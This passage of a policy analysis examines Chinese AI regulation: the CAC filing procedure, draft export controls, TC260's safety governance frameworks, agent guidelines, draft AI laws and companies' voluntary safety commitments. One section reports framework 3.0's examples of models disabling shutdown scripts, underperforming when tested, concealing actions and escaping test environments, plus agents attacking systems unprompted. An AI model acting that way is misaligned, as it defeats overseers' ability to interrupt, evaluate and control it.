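2. It prepares a second set of documents, including a security self-assessment, the user agreement, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It creates test accounts so that the CAC's provincial office can try the model before launch.
4. If officials are unhappy with the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
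5. Once the filing succeeds, the provincial office announces it, and the national CAC adds the service to a list that it updates periodically.

Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices test models themselves, while others said that these offices only forward the documents to Beijing. Some also said that the CAC had handed the tests to outside agencies. They all expected content to be the main concern. A company can't formally fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, but repeated attempts can take a long time. Prepared companies can also get through quickly. Hogue-Spears points out that Baidu opened its chatbot to the public 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect.

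Bit Wise quotes two scholars who disagree about the procedure. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, says developers must register with local offices rather than obtain a licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Sheehan's reading fits the evidence better for public chatbots, because officials who only had to check that the paperwork was complete would not need test accounts or repeated rounds of changes. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2026 overview for lawyers, also places the filing before launch.

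The Chinese state can refuse to approve a chatbot, but this power rests more on administrative practice than on the wording of the law. Regulators could therefore start asking about cyberattacks or pathogens without a new statute, but outsiders might never know if they later stopped.

The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required a security assessment before any generative AI service opened to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final text is narrower, but Bit Wise found that officials interpret it broadly and apply it to nearly all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some business products.

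### Filings and enforcement

The number of filed services grew from 190 in August 2024 to 748 at the end of 2025. The second figure comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 products had gone through a lighter local registration for apps that simply call an already filed model.

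The filing covers some models that run on a user's own device. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) counts seven services running on phones among those accepted in July and August.

The CAC accepted 133 services in September and October, or about two a day. Only one service changed its filed details in that time, although developers update their models far more often. Some new versions may appear in the list as new services, but many updates seem to leave no public record. A chatbot that had few dangerous capabilities when officials tried it could gain more in a later version. Hogue-Spears's proposal for closer control of changes addresses this problem.

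Companies that skip the procedure risk losing access to the Chinese market. Lawfare reports that they face removal from app stores, fines or suspension under the revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026. These penalties matter far more than the fines in the 2022 rules, which are capped at 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000).

Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes a four-month CAC campaign against harmful AI content, begun in April 2026, that also checked whether large models had completed their filings. By July, regulators had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many products lacked a filing. By then, Huawei had also added a check of AI filings to its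 app store's review process.

The penalties regulators have publicised mostly concern content. In April, for example, they punished three platforms for failing to label AI-generated material, with measures including warnings and orders to correct the problem, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The July results mention DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba only as companies that had strengthened their controls. They credit MiniMax with blocking attempts to use AI to write viruses and phishing software, so regulators treat some cyber misuse as part of a platform's responsibilities. But a company can block the requests it notices without measuring how capable its model is at hacking.

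### How quickly Beijing can add duties

China's rules on AI companions (chatbots that play a friend, partner or relative) support the claim that Beijing can extend its system quickly. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July, about seven months after the draft. By comparison, New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year and a half after it first passed.

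AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compares the draft and final rules. The final rules forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or family members, require parental consent for users under 14, and create separate modes for different age groups. Other duties became lighter. The draft covered all "human-like" AI, but the final version covers only services that provide continuous emotional interaction. The draft would also have required a human to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user seemed suicidal, while the final version requires providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. By the end of October, a companion service had appeared among the CAC's new filings.

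This is good evidence that China can make rules quickly, but weaker evidence about how it would regulate catastrophic risk. An official can find many breaches of the companion rules by opening the app and talking to it. To check whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, officials would need specialists, a reliable test and a decision about how much help is too much. Companies would probably also press for lighter duties, as they may have done with the companion rules. China could therefore issue a catastrophic-risk rule within months that requires little of developers.

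### The draft export controls

China's commerce ministry is seeking a separate power over models that leave the country. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (July 2026) summarised a Reuters report that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters.

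According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not giving foreign customers access to one through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

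The open-source exemption leaves open whether a developer needs a licence to post a model's weights for the first time. The ministry would have nothing left to license once weights are public, but a first release might require one of the simplified licences if the model falls under a listed technology. If officials read the draft that way, the state would gain a legal power over open-weight releases that the filing procedure doesn't clearly give it. Officials seem unlikely to use that power to stop such releases altogether. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the controls in the title of its October brief as "not the end of open weight".

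Export controls also have a different purpose from frontier rules, since they govern who outside China receives a technology. A company could comply with them by keeping a dangerous model from foreigners, even if it offered the model to millions of people in China and never tested it for catastrophic capabilities. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models had the same limitation.

### Releases outside the filing procedure

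Critics reply that the filing procedure covers public services in China, while many of the most important decisions about a model are made elsewhere. Hogue-Spears accepts this premise, writing that the Interim Measures regulate the service, not the model.

The CAC could keep a chatbot with dangerous hacking skills off the Chinese market for months, but gaps in the Interim Measures mean its developer could still use the model internally, sell access abroad and probably post the weights. The state would have no control over copies in other countries.

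Regulators have some legal language they could use against the release of weights. A developer whose weights run inside other companies' products looks much like a "technical supporter" under the deep-synthesis rules. But the registry those rules refer to accepts any complete set of materials, and its first deadline falls after the service has started. The 2026 campaign removed nine open-source datasets, which shows that regulators are willing to act against open-source material, though not necessarily against models.

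Trivium China wrote in July 2026 that regulators have no standard way to block a model before release or to decide who can have it. This seems to contradict Bit Wise's finding that officials can keep a model offline, but the two are probably describing different things. Bit Wise studied public services inside China, while Trivium China was writing about model releases in general, including releases abroad.

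One newer rule applies to work inside companies. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions finalised measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to put AI projects through an ethics committee review before they proceed. Outside experts must also review certain high-risk projects. Legal 500 lists the main examples: systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a significant effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. The last category is the closest to concerns about loss of control. A model that could help design a pathogen does not clearly fit any of the three, and the company's own committee may conduct the first review.

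The critics are therefore right about the texts, at least for internal use and sales abroad, and probably for open weights too. Informal pressure may cover part of the gap. An August 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, with Sheehan as a guest, discussed why it would be "very bold and self-destructive behavior" for a Chinese developer to release a frontier model without warning officials. Any developer with a business in China depends on the goodwill of regulators who can suspend its services. That gives it a reason to warn officials, though it can only warn them about dangers it has found.

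### A power that regulators have not used

The procedure also doesn't require anyone to look for catastrophic capabilities. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) noted that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both came out seemingly without close scrutiny. One contributor wrote that the government does not appear to monitor new models for cyber or biological capabilities, but that developers, who talk to regulators regularly, would probably seek informal approval for a model they knew to be dangerous.

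Outsiders made these judgements, and officials may have examined both models privately. But neither the 2022 rules nor the Interim Measures required Zhipu or Moonshot to run such tests. Whether a rule is comparable depends on what the law requires of developers, so the filing procedure falls short however much discretion officials have.

The discretion still has value, because if a Chinese company told the CAC that its new chatbot could help someone attack a power grid, officials could block its release. Western frontier rules give officials little power to do this. But China's advantage depends on somebody recognising the danger and officials choosing to act. ChinaTalk's contributors were unsure that officials would act. Asked what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos, three of them put the chance of a release with minimal intervention at 20, 35 and 45 per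 cent.

### Who would run the tests

The remaining doubt is about the testers, because the CAC's experience is in online content. A test account also shows officials only what an ordinary user would see, not what the model could do if it didn't refuse requests.

The law would probably let officials get deeper access. Article 19 of the Interim Measures obliges companies to provide "necessary technical, data, and other supports" during inspections, and Article 28 of the 2022 rules imposes a similar duty. Neither text requires inspectors to have any particular expertise.

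The CAC is also short of time. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering requiring the full procedure only for high-risk models. The number of filed services has risen more than sixfold since then. But only a few Chinese companies train models near the frontier, so a small specialist team could examine those models closely if the CAC separated them from the hundreds of ordinary chatbots. The EU and the American states already separate models this way, based on how much computation was used to train them.

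A shortage of expertise is a weaker objection than the other two, because the government can hire specialists or borrow them from universities and state laboratories. Independent specialists may be harder to find. Another ChinaTalk contributor warned that everyone with the technical knowledge to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. State laboratories that train their own models have such a stake, so the CAC would have to decide how far to trust their advice on whether a competitor's model is safe to release.

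## The view that China is moving towards frontier rules

Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, but no rule yet requires anyone to check it for dangerous capabilities before release. Analysts who hold the third view expect this to change, because they see catastrophic risk entering Chinese governance in stages. First, experts working under the CAC describe a risk in an advisory document. Standards committees then work out how to test for it, and ministries or the legislature later make some of the tests compulsory. The EU did the opposite, passing its law first and settling most of the details afterwards.

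President Xi Jinping gave this view its strongest political support in July 2026. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch both its intrinsic and its derivative risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). "Intrinsic" and "derivative" risks are also headings in the AI Safety Governance Framework, an advisory document from TC260, the standards committee under the CAC. Chinese ministries tend to build their plans around such phrases, though a speech places no duty on a company. CCTV's *筑牢技术底座 “人工智能+”加出新速度、新高度、新成效催生经济新增长点* (2026) reports that in August Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, also spoke of keeping AI under human control. He promised monitoring of AI safety risks, a database of vulnerabilities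 in AI products, and research on aligning models with human values.

### Three versions of one framework

TC260 published the first version of the framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. It also notes that the CAC has not hurried to issue more binding law since its generative AI rules, and keeps its influence through these yearly updates. The third version came out on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance with state research institutes and companies.

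The passages on loss of control in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* have changed a great deal. Version 1.0 (2024) listed the subject last under "ethical risks", warning that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Its countermeasures for ethical risks were filters against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in key sectors, which had little to do with an AI that resists its operators. The 2025 version added a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer point out that it also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

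TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of this risk as something that has already happened. Among the risks inherent in models, alongside hallucination, the drafters list models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. They give three examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.
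- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The drafters conclude that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control and interrupt a model and whether safety evaluations still work.

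The opening principles also go further than in 2024. The first version promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the third adds risks to human survival and development. The third version also calls for active study of consensus norms on catastrophic AI risks, which is the principles' most direct reference to such risks. But this commits nobody to more than study and does not specify who would have to agree. The third version's fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, singles out AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control.

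The first version of the framework, released in 2024, acknowledged that AI could greatly lower the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 version added that terrorists might get the relevant knowledge through retrieval, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answers. The main countermeasure in both versions is to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. That may reduce what a model knows, but it would do little against retrieval, since a model can look up documents it was not trained on.

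The central government has also begun to mention weapons risks from AI. AI Safety in China reports that a November 2025 white paper on arms control described risks from the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". The white paper's passages on biological and nuclear weapons did not mention AI, so it is only limited evidence of a move towards frontier rules.

The 2024 version described people using AI as a tool for cyberattacks, for example to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords or write malicious code. The 2026 version gives cyberattacks their own heading and adds a case with no human attacker, in which an agent with a legitimate task goes beyond its rules, decides by itself to attack a system, and does so. TC260 says this could cause large incidents without any warning. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a similar case.

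Chinese officials also have a more immediate reason to worry about cyberattacks. The day before version 3.0 came out, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A government that mainly fears foreign models might focus on defending power grids and banks, and leave the obligations on DeepSeek and Moonshot largely unchanged.

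The drafters took longer to address the risks of open weights. The 2024 version recommended open-source release to make China's supply chain more secure, and warned only that flaws in a foundation model could pass to products built on it. The 2025 version said open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but its only countermeasure was to better assess how flaws spread. The 2026 version identifies the central problem, which is that users of an open model can remove or weaken its safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy.

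### Risk grades and advice to developers

Version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists them in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system's grade depends on what people use it for, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 keeps these three factors and calls for safety measures that match the grade.

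The scale fits frontier models poorly because two of its factors concern use. A very capable model that its developer runs only in-house would rate high on intelligence but low on breadth of use. A model with open weights has no single use to grade. Regulators could decide that a high enough level of intelligence is sufficient by itself. But the scale seems designed for applications, such as a diagnostic system in a hospital, and the national standard that TC260 is drafting from it has "Artificial Intelligence Application" in its title.

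The advice to developers is fairly general. Version 1.0 gave them ten recommendations, including regular safety tests, simulated environments for testing, and detailed reports with plans for improvement. None mentions weapons, and none involves deciding in advance what result would make a developer hold a model back, which is the core of a Western safety framework. The 2025 version reorganised the advice around the stages of a system's life and expanded it to more than 30 measures, such as checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment.

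Version 3.0 keeps separate guidance for development, deployment, operation and use. The part for developers of models and algorithms is about two pages long, while an appendix on managing the risks of agents is nine. This emphasis on agents fits the account of Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, who in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) attributed the revision mainly to the change from models that answer questions to agents whose actions affect the physical world.

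CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes how officials and state researchers expect companies to apply the framework. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, outlined three layers of evaluation, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. If China made this compulsory for catastrophic risk, it would go beyond California, which requires no outside check. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Without routine guardrail testing, China is some way from testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

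### How advice becomes a duty

None of the three versions is legally binding. China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal government rules to create penalties, so TC260 cannot attach a fine to its framework. Wen called the framework a non-mandatory yardstick that regulators can measure a company against. A careful company will probably take it into account, since the same regulators decide whether to accept its filings.

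Technical standards stand between this kind of advice and law. Some are mandatory, but even a recommended one can acquire force in several ways:

- A law or ministry rule can refer to it, so that a company departing from the standard breaks the rule.
- A regulator can use it to judge applications, as happens with GB/T 45654-2025 in the filing procedure.
- The authorities can turn its content into a mandatory standard if this protects health, life, property or national security.
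- A company can declare publicly that it follows the standard, and is then liable to its customers if its product falls short.

The last route works somewhat like California's law, which holds large developers to the frameworks they wrote. The other routes let officials make a text more binding in steps, after companies have had time to try it out.

The labelling of AI-generated content shows that a recommendation in a Chinese framework can become an enforced rule. In September 2024, the first framework called for standards and regulations on visible and hidden labels. Sheehan and Singer recount that TC260 drafted a map of the standards it would need four months later, and that some of those on labelling were in force by the following autumn. The main one is a mandatory standard, which took effect in September 2025 together with a CAC rule on the same subject. By April 2026, about 19 months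 after the recommendation, regulators were punishing platforms for missing labels. Labelling had a head start, however, because the 2022 rules on deep synthesis already required some labels.

In the paragraph just before the one on labels, the same 2024 document made a proposal much closer to Western frontier rules. It said that China should register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, for which it gave no figure, and should require those systems to have safety protection from design to maintenance. The committee's labelling proposal, which was about content, became law. But two years later, no register of highly capable models exists, and companies still file their services according to their influence on public opinion.

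Risk grading has also moved more slowly than labelling. TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on it ten days after publishing the second framework. Almost seven months later, in April 2026, classification and grading was still on the committee's list of priorities for the year. In one case the rules moved backwards, because the 2024 sentence on biological weapons and self-replication was left out when TC260's generative AI requirements became a national standard.

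### Steps with more force

China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, the law's first mention of the subject. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. AI Safety in China notes that the article is in a chapter on what the government will support and promote, and that it creates no new obligation for developers. The article does, however, give officials a statutory basis for saying that AI risk assessment is part of their job.

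A practice guide that TC260 published a month earlier is more specific. It describes how companies should prepare for AI security incidents, sorts incidents into four levels of severity, and sets up channels for reporting significant ones to regulators. The guide counts an AI sharing hacking techniques as an incident, but it does not cover help with biological or chemical weapons, or a model that escapes control. Still, Western laws also rely on such reporting channels, and new types of incident would be fairly easy to add.

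The CAC and other agencies came closer to addressing loss of control in their May 2026 guidelines on AI agents. They asked developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. They listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning and the manipulation of algorithms, and said that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. "Operational loss of control" seems mostly to mean an agent deleting files or spending money without permission. But the ability to interrupt an agent would also matter in a much worse case, and developers have to build it beforehand.

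The agent guidelines followed a scare over OpenClaw, an agent program that spread quickly in China early in 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. By the end of March the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security had issued their own warnings, and TC260 soon produced a draft guide to installing and running the program safely. Chinese agencies can evidently respond to a new danger within weeks when millions of people are already using the product, but they have no such prompt to act on catastrophic risk until something has gone wrong.

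On 20 March 2026, TC260 also announced a working group on AI safety, which it had previously handled in a group that also covered quantum computing. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the new group. The vice-chairs come from the national emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a state security-testing centre and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

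This appointment is some of the better evidence for the third view, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more than most Chinese institutions to evaluate frontier risks. The group's first list of priorities is weaker evidence. It covers grading applications, companies' security capability, AI companions, agents, guardrails, and protecting data and personal information. Work on agents and guardrails could address catastrophic risks, but nothing on the list requires it.

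The tests that state institutes are building offer mixed evidence that China is moving towards frontier rules. In February 2026 CAICT released the second edition of its AI Safety Benchmark, which added a frontier safety category covering deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the testing CAICT announced for the first half of the year included only some of the new risks, and its first results dealt with agents that run on users' own devices.

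Another institute under the same ministry began a separate benchmark in July. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the national standard for generative AI. The institute has probably adopted that standard's list, in which case its benchmark will add little on catastrophic risk. Of the two, CAICT's benchmark is the one a future frontier rule could use.

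### Drafts and plans for an AI law

China has no national law dedicated to AI. The State Council, the country's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. Legal scholars have written their own drafts, which have begun to address catastrophic risk.

A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined the fourth edition of its model law in early 2026. The draft would require foundation model developers to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" and take technical measures against catastrophes that loss of control or cascading failures might cause. The same duties would apply to agents. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, who published a rival draft in 2024, have called for safety standards for frontier technology, early warning, emergency response and accountability for extreme risks. Some people now contribute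 to both groups, which makes a common proposal more likely.

Zhou Hui, who leads the Academy's drafting, wants to go further than any Western frontier law. He would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The EU can have a model withdrawn from its market, but it has no comparable power to stop a company from training one. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

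Experts also disagree about open weights. In an article in *Science*, Zhou and other scholars, writing with employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, praised China's exemption for open-source models but recommended "a more cautious approach" at the frontier. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models. They would place a model in the highest tier if it is very capable and could do serious harm if misused. This tier would select models by capability, as the Western laws try to do.

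Chinese officials spoke more often about an AI law in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its research on AI legislation that year. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, went further and promised faster progress on an "AI law", as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reports.

The most detailed statement came at an NDRC press conference on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the agency's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. Xinhua's *深化拓展“人工智能+”行动 推动海洋经济高质量发展* (魏 and 邹, 2026) places this work in the 15th Five-Year Plan period (2026 to 2030). Wang also promised regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can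 test new products under supervision. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) adds that the government plans further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

The reference to the whole life cycle could be important, because such a standard could cover training, internal use and perhaps the release of weights, which the filing procedure mostly does not cover. But the NDRC is a planning agency and does not pass laws. The legislature's standing committee normally considers a bill three times, so even a bill introduced early in 2027 might take most of that year to pass.

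### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics begin with the order of Beijing's priorities. TC260 describes innovation and development as the first task in the same paragraph that calls for norms on catastrophic risk. The NDRC's July statement put the AI law after faster innovation and wider use of AI. Sheehan and Singer, who take the framework seriously, still judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice. But the order of such phrases proves little by itself, since Washington's June 2026 executive order also puts innovation before security in its title.

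CNR's *佳话现场丨“十五五”培育壮大新动能 政策发力点进一步明晰* (2026) lists the AI risks that Wang Ruomeng discussed in November: lost jobs, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private data, and emotional dependence on chatbots. A comprehensive law on these risks would be substantial, but it would not address catastrophic risk. Wang came closer to that subject in a passage reported in Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). After mentioning several AI safety incidents around the world that year, Wang called for countries to develop safety standards together and coordinate their warnings. This was a proposal for diplomacy and did not cover what Chinese developers must do.

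A long CAICT report from November 2025 gave the sceptics another argument. It ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control over very advanced AI received a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, seemed unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance.

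A ranking of this kind will nearly always put catastrophic risks low, because they are rare and involve abilities that models are only beginning to acquire. The same report describes CAICT's tests for a risk it considers current. Non-experts could get working attack code from 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and CAICT rated two of the models high risk and nine medium. CAICT wrote the report before the incidents of 2026 and added loss of control to its benchmark three months later, so its view of how likely catastrophic risks are may already have changed. In September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) still found that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable.

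The sceptics' best argument is that none of the official texts sets a date by which developers must test for catastrophic capabilities, a threshold for which companies are covered, or a penalty for releasing a dangerous model. The threshold may be the hardest of these to add. TC260 has known since 2024 that it would need one, and it could easily copy a figure for training computation from EU or California rules. But a figure low enough to cover DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot would impose new costs on the companies that Beijing is relying on to catch up with the United States. Officials would also have to decide whether those companies could keep publishing their model weights.

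## Whether Chinese firms kept their voluntary safety promises

A developer can test its models or hold one back even if no legal threshold requires it. Three Chinese companies promised to do both when they signed the same commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those three and fourteen others also signed a milder Chinese version.

How much weight these promises deserve depends partly on one's view of Chinese regulation. They carry no penalties, so people who think Chinese rules control only content have little reason to give them much weight. People who expect China to adopt frontier rules can point out that some earlier Chinese regulations grew out of industry pledges. If Beijing already controls releases informally, the weight of the promises depends largely on whether officials would make companies keep them. On all three views, it matters whether the companies kept their promises.

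### The Seoul Commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, asked each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to:

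- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights
- state what it would do if a model reached a threshold anyway

Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Neither California's law nor New York's requires this.

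The commitments allow companies to change their approach later if they publish their reasons, and to withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive. They also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company some months behind the leaders could therefore argue that they don't apply to its models, though having just signed them would make that argument less convincing.

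Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed in May 2024. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, spoke of the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, bringing the total to twenty. The Paris summit opened three days later, so the newcomers had almost no time to meet the deadline.

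That was the last change to the list of signatories, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei are not on it. According to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and those that stayed away did not necessarily lack interest.

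### The Chinese commitments

Most of those companies signed a domestic pledge instead. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, announced its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists seventeen signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud business, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Moonshot did not sign this pledge either.

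Singer found that the Chinese text was very similar to the Seoul text, with identical language in places, and concluded that its drafters had probably used the Seoul text as a model. But the two differ a good deal on what a company should do about a dangerous model.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AI Industry Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | By insiders and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By dedicated experts, before a release or update; no mention of severe threats |
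| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on its implementation; share more with the home government | Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, limits and potential risks |
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and check whether a model has reached that point | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Withholding a model | Do not develop or deploy it if the risk stays above the threshold | Nothing |
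| Open-source releases | Nothing specific | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | None |

The English version of the Chinese commitments does not support Singer's claim that both texts promise red-teaming to identify severe threats. For large models, it prioritises testing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep that promise by checking that its chatbot gives sound medical and legal advice, without asking it about pathogens.

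The "baselines" are the closest the Chinese text comes to a threshold, but it does not specify which risks they should cover or what a company must do when a model falls short. Singer, who also noticed this gap, suggested that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to help the economy and was still trying to repair the reputation it got from its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The line on open-source releases addresses a subject that the Seoul text neglects and that matters more in China, where so many developers publish their weights. However, the signatories can decide for themselves which measures are "appropriate".

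### A second round, and a new association

In 2025 the commitments gained another sponsor, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which had launched that February on the sidelines of the Paris summit as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Its best-known members include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

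CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Some of its member institutions test models, but the association does not, and it imposes no binding requirements on developers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget. The association is therefore badly placed to check whether companies keep their promises.

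In July 2025, CnAISDA hosted the release of revised commitments at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the first five unchanged. The sixth, previously about research on frontier safety, now also covered preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk scenarios, without defining either term. It no longer mentioned agents or robots. A new seventh commitment was about taking part in international dialogue.

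A website published with the revision summarised 43 practices that companies use to carry out the commitments. Concordia AI judged the practices too generic to reveal much about what any one company does. The site also listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Given the businesses they are in, their joining did little to extend the pledge among frontier developers.

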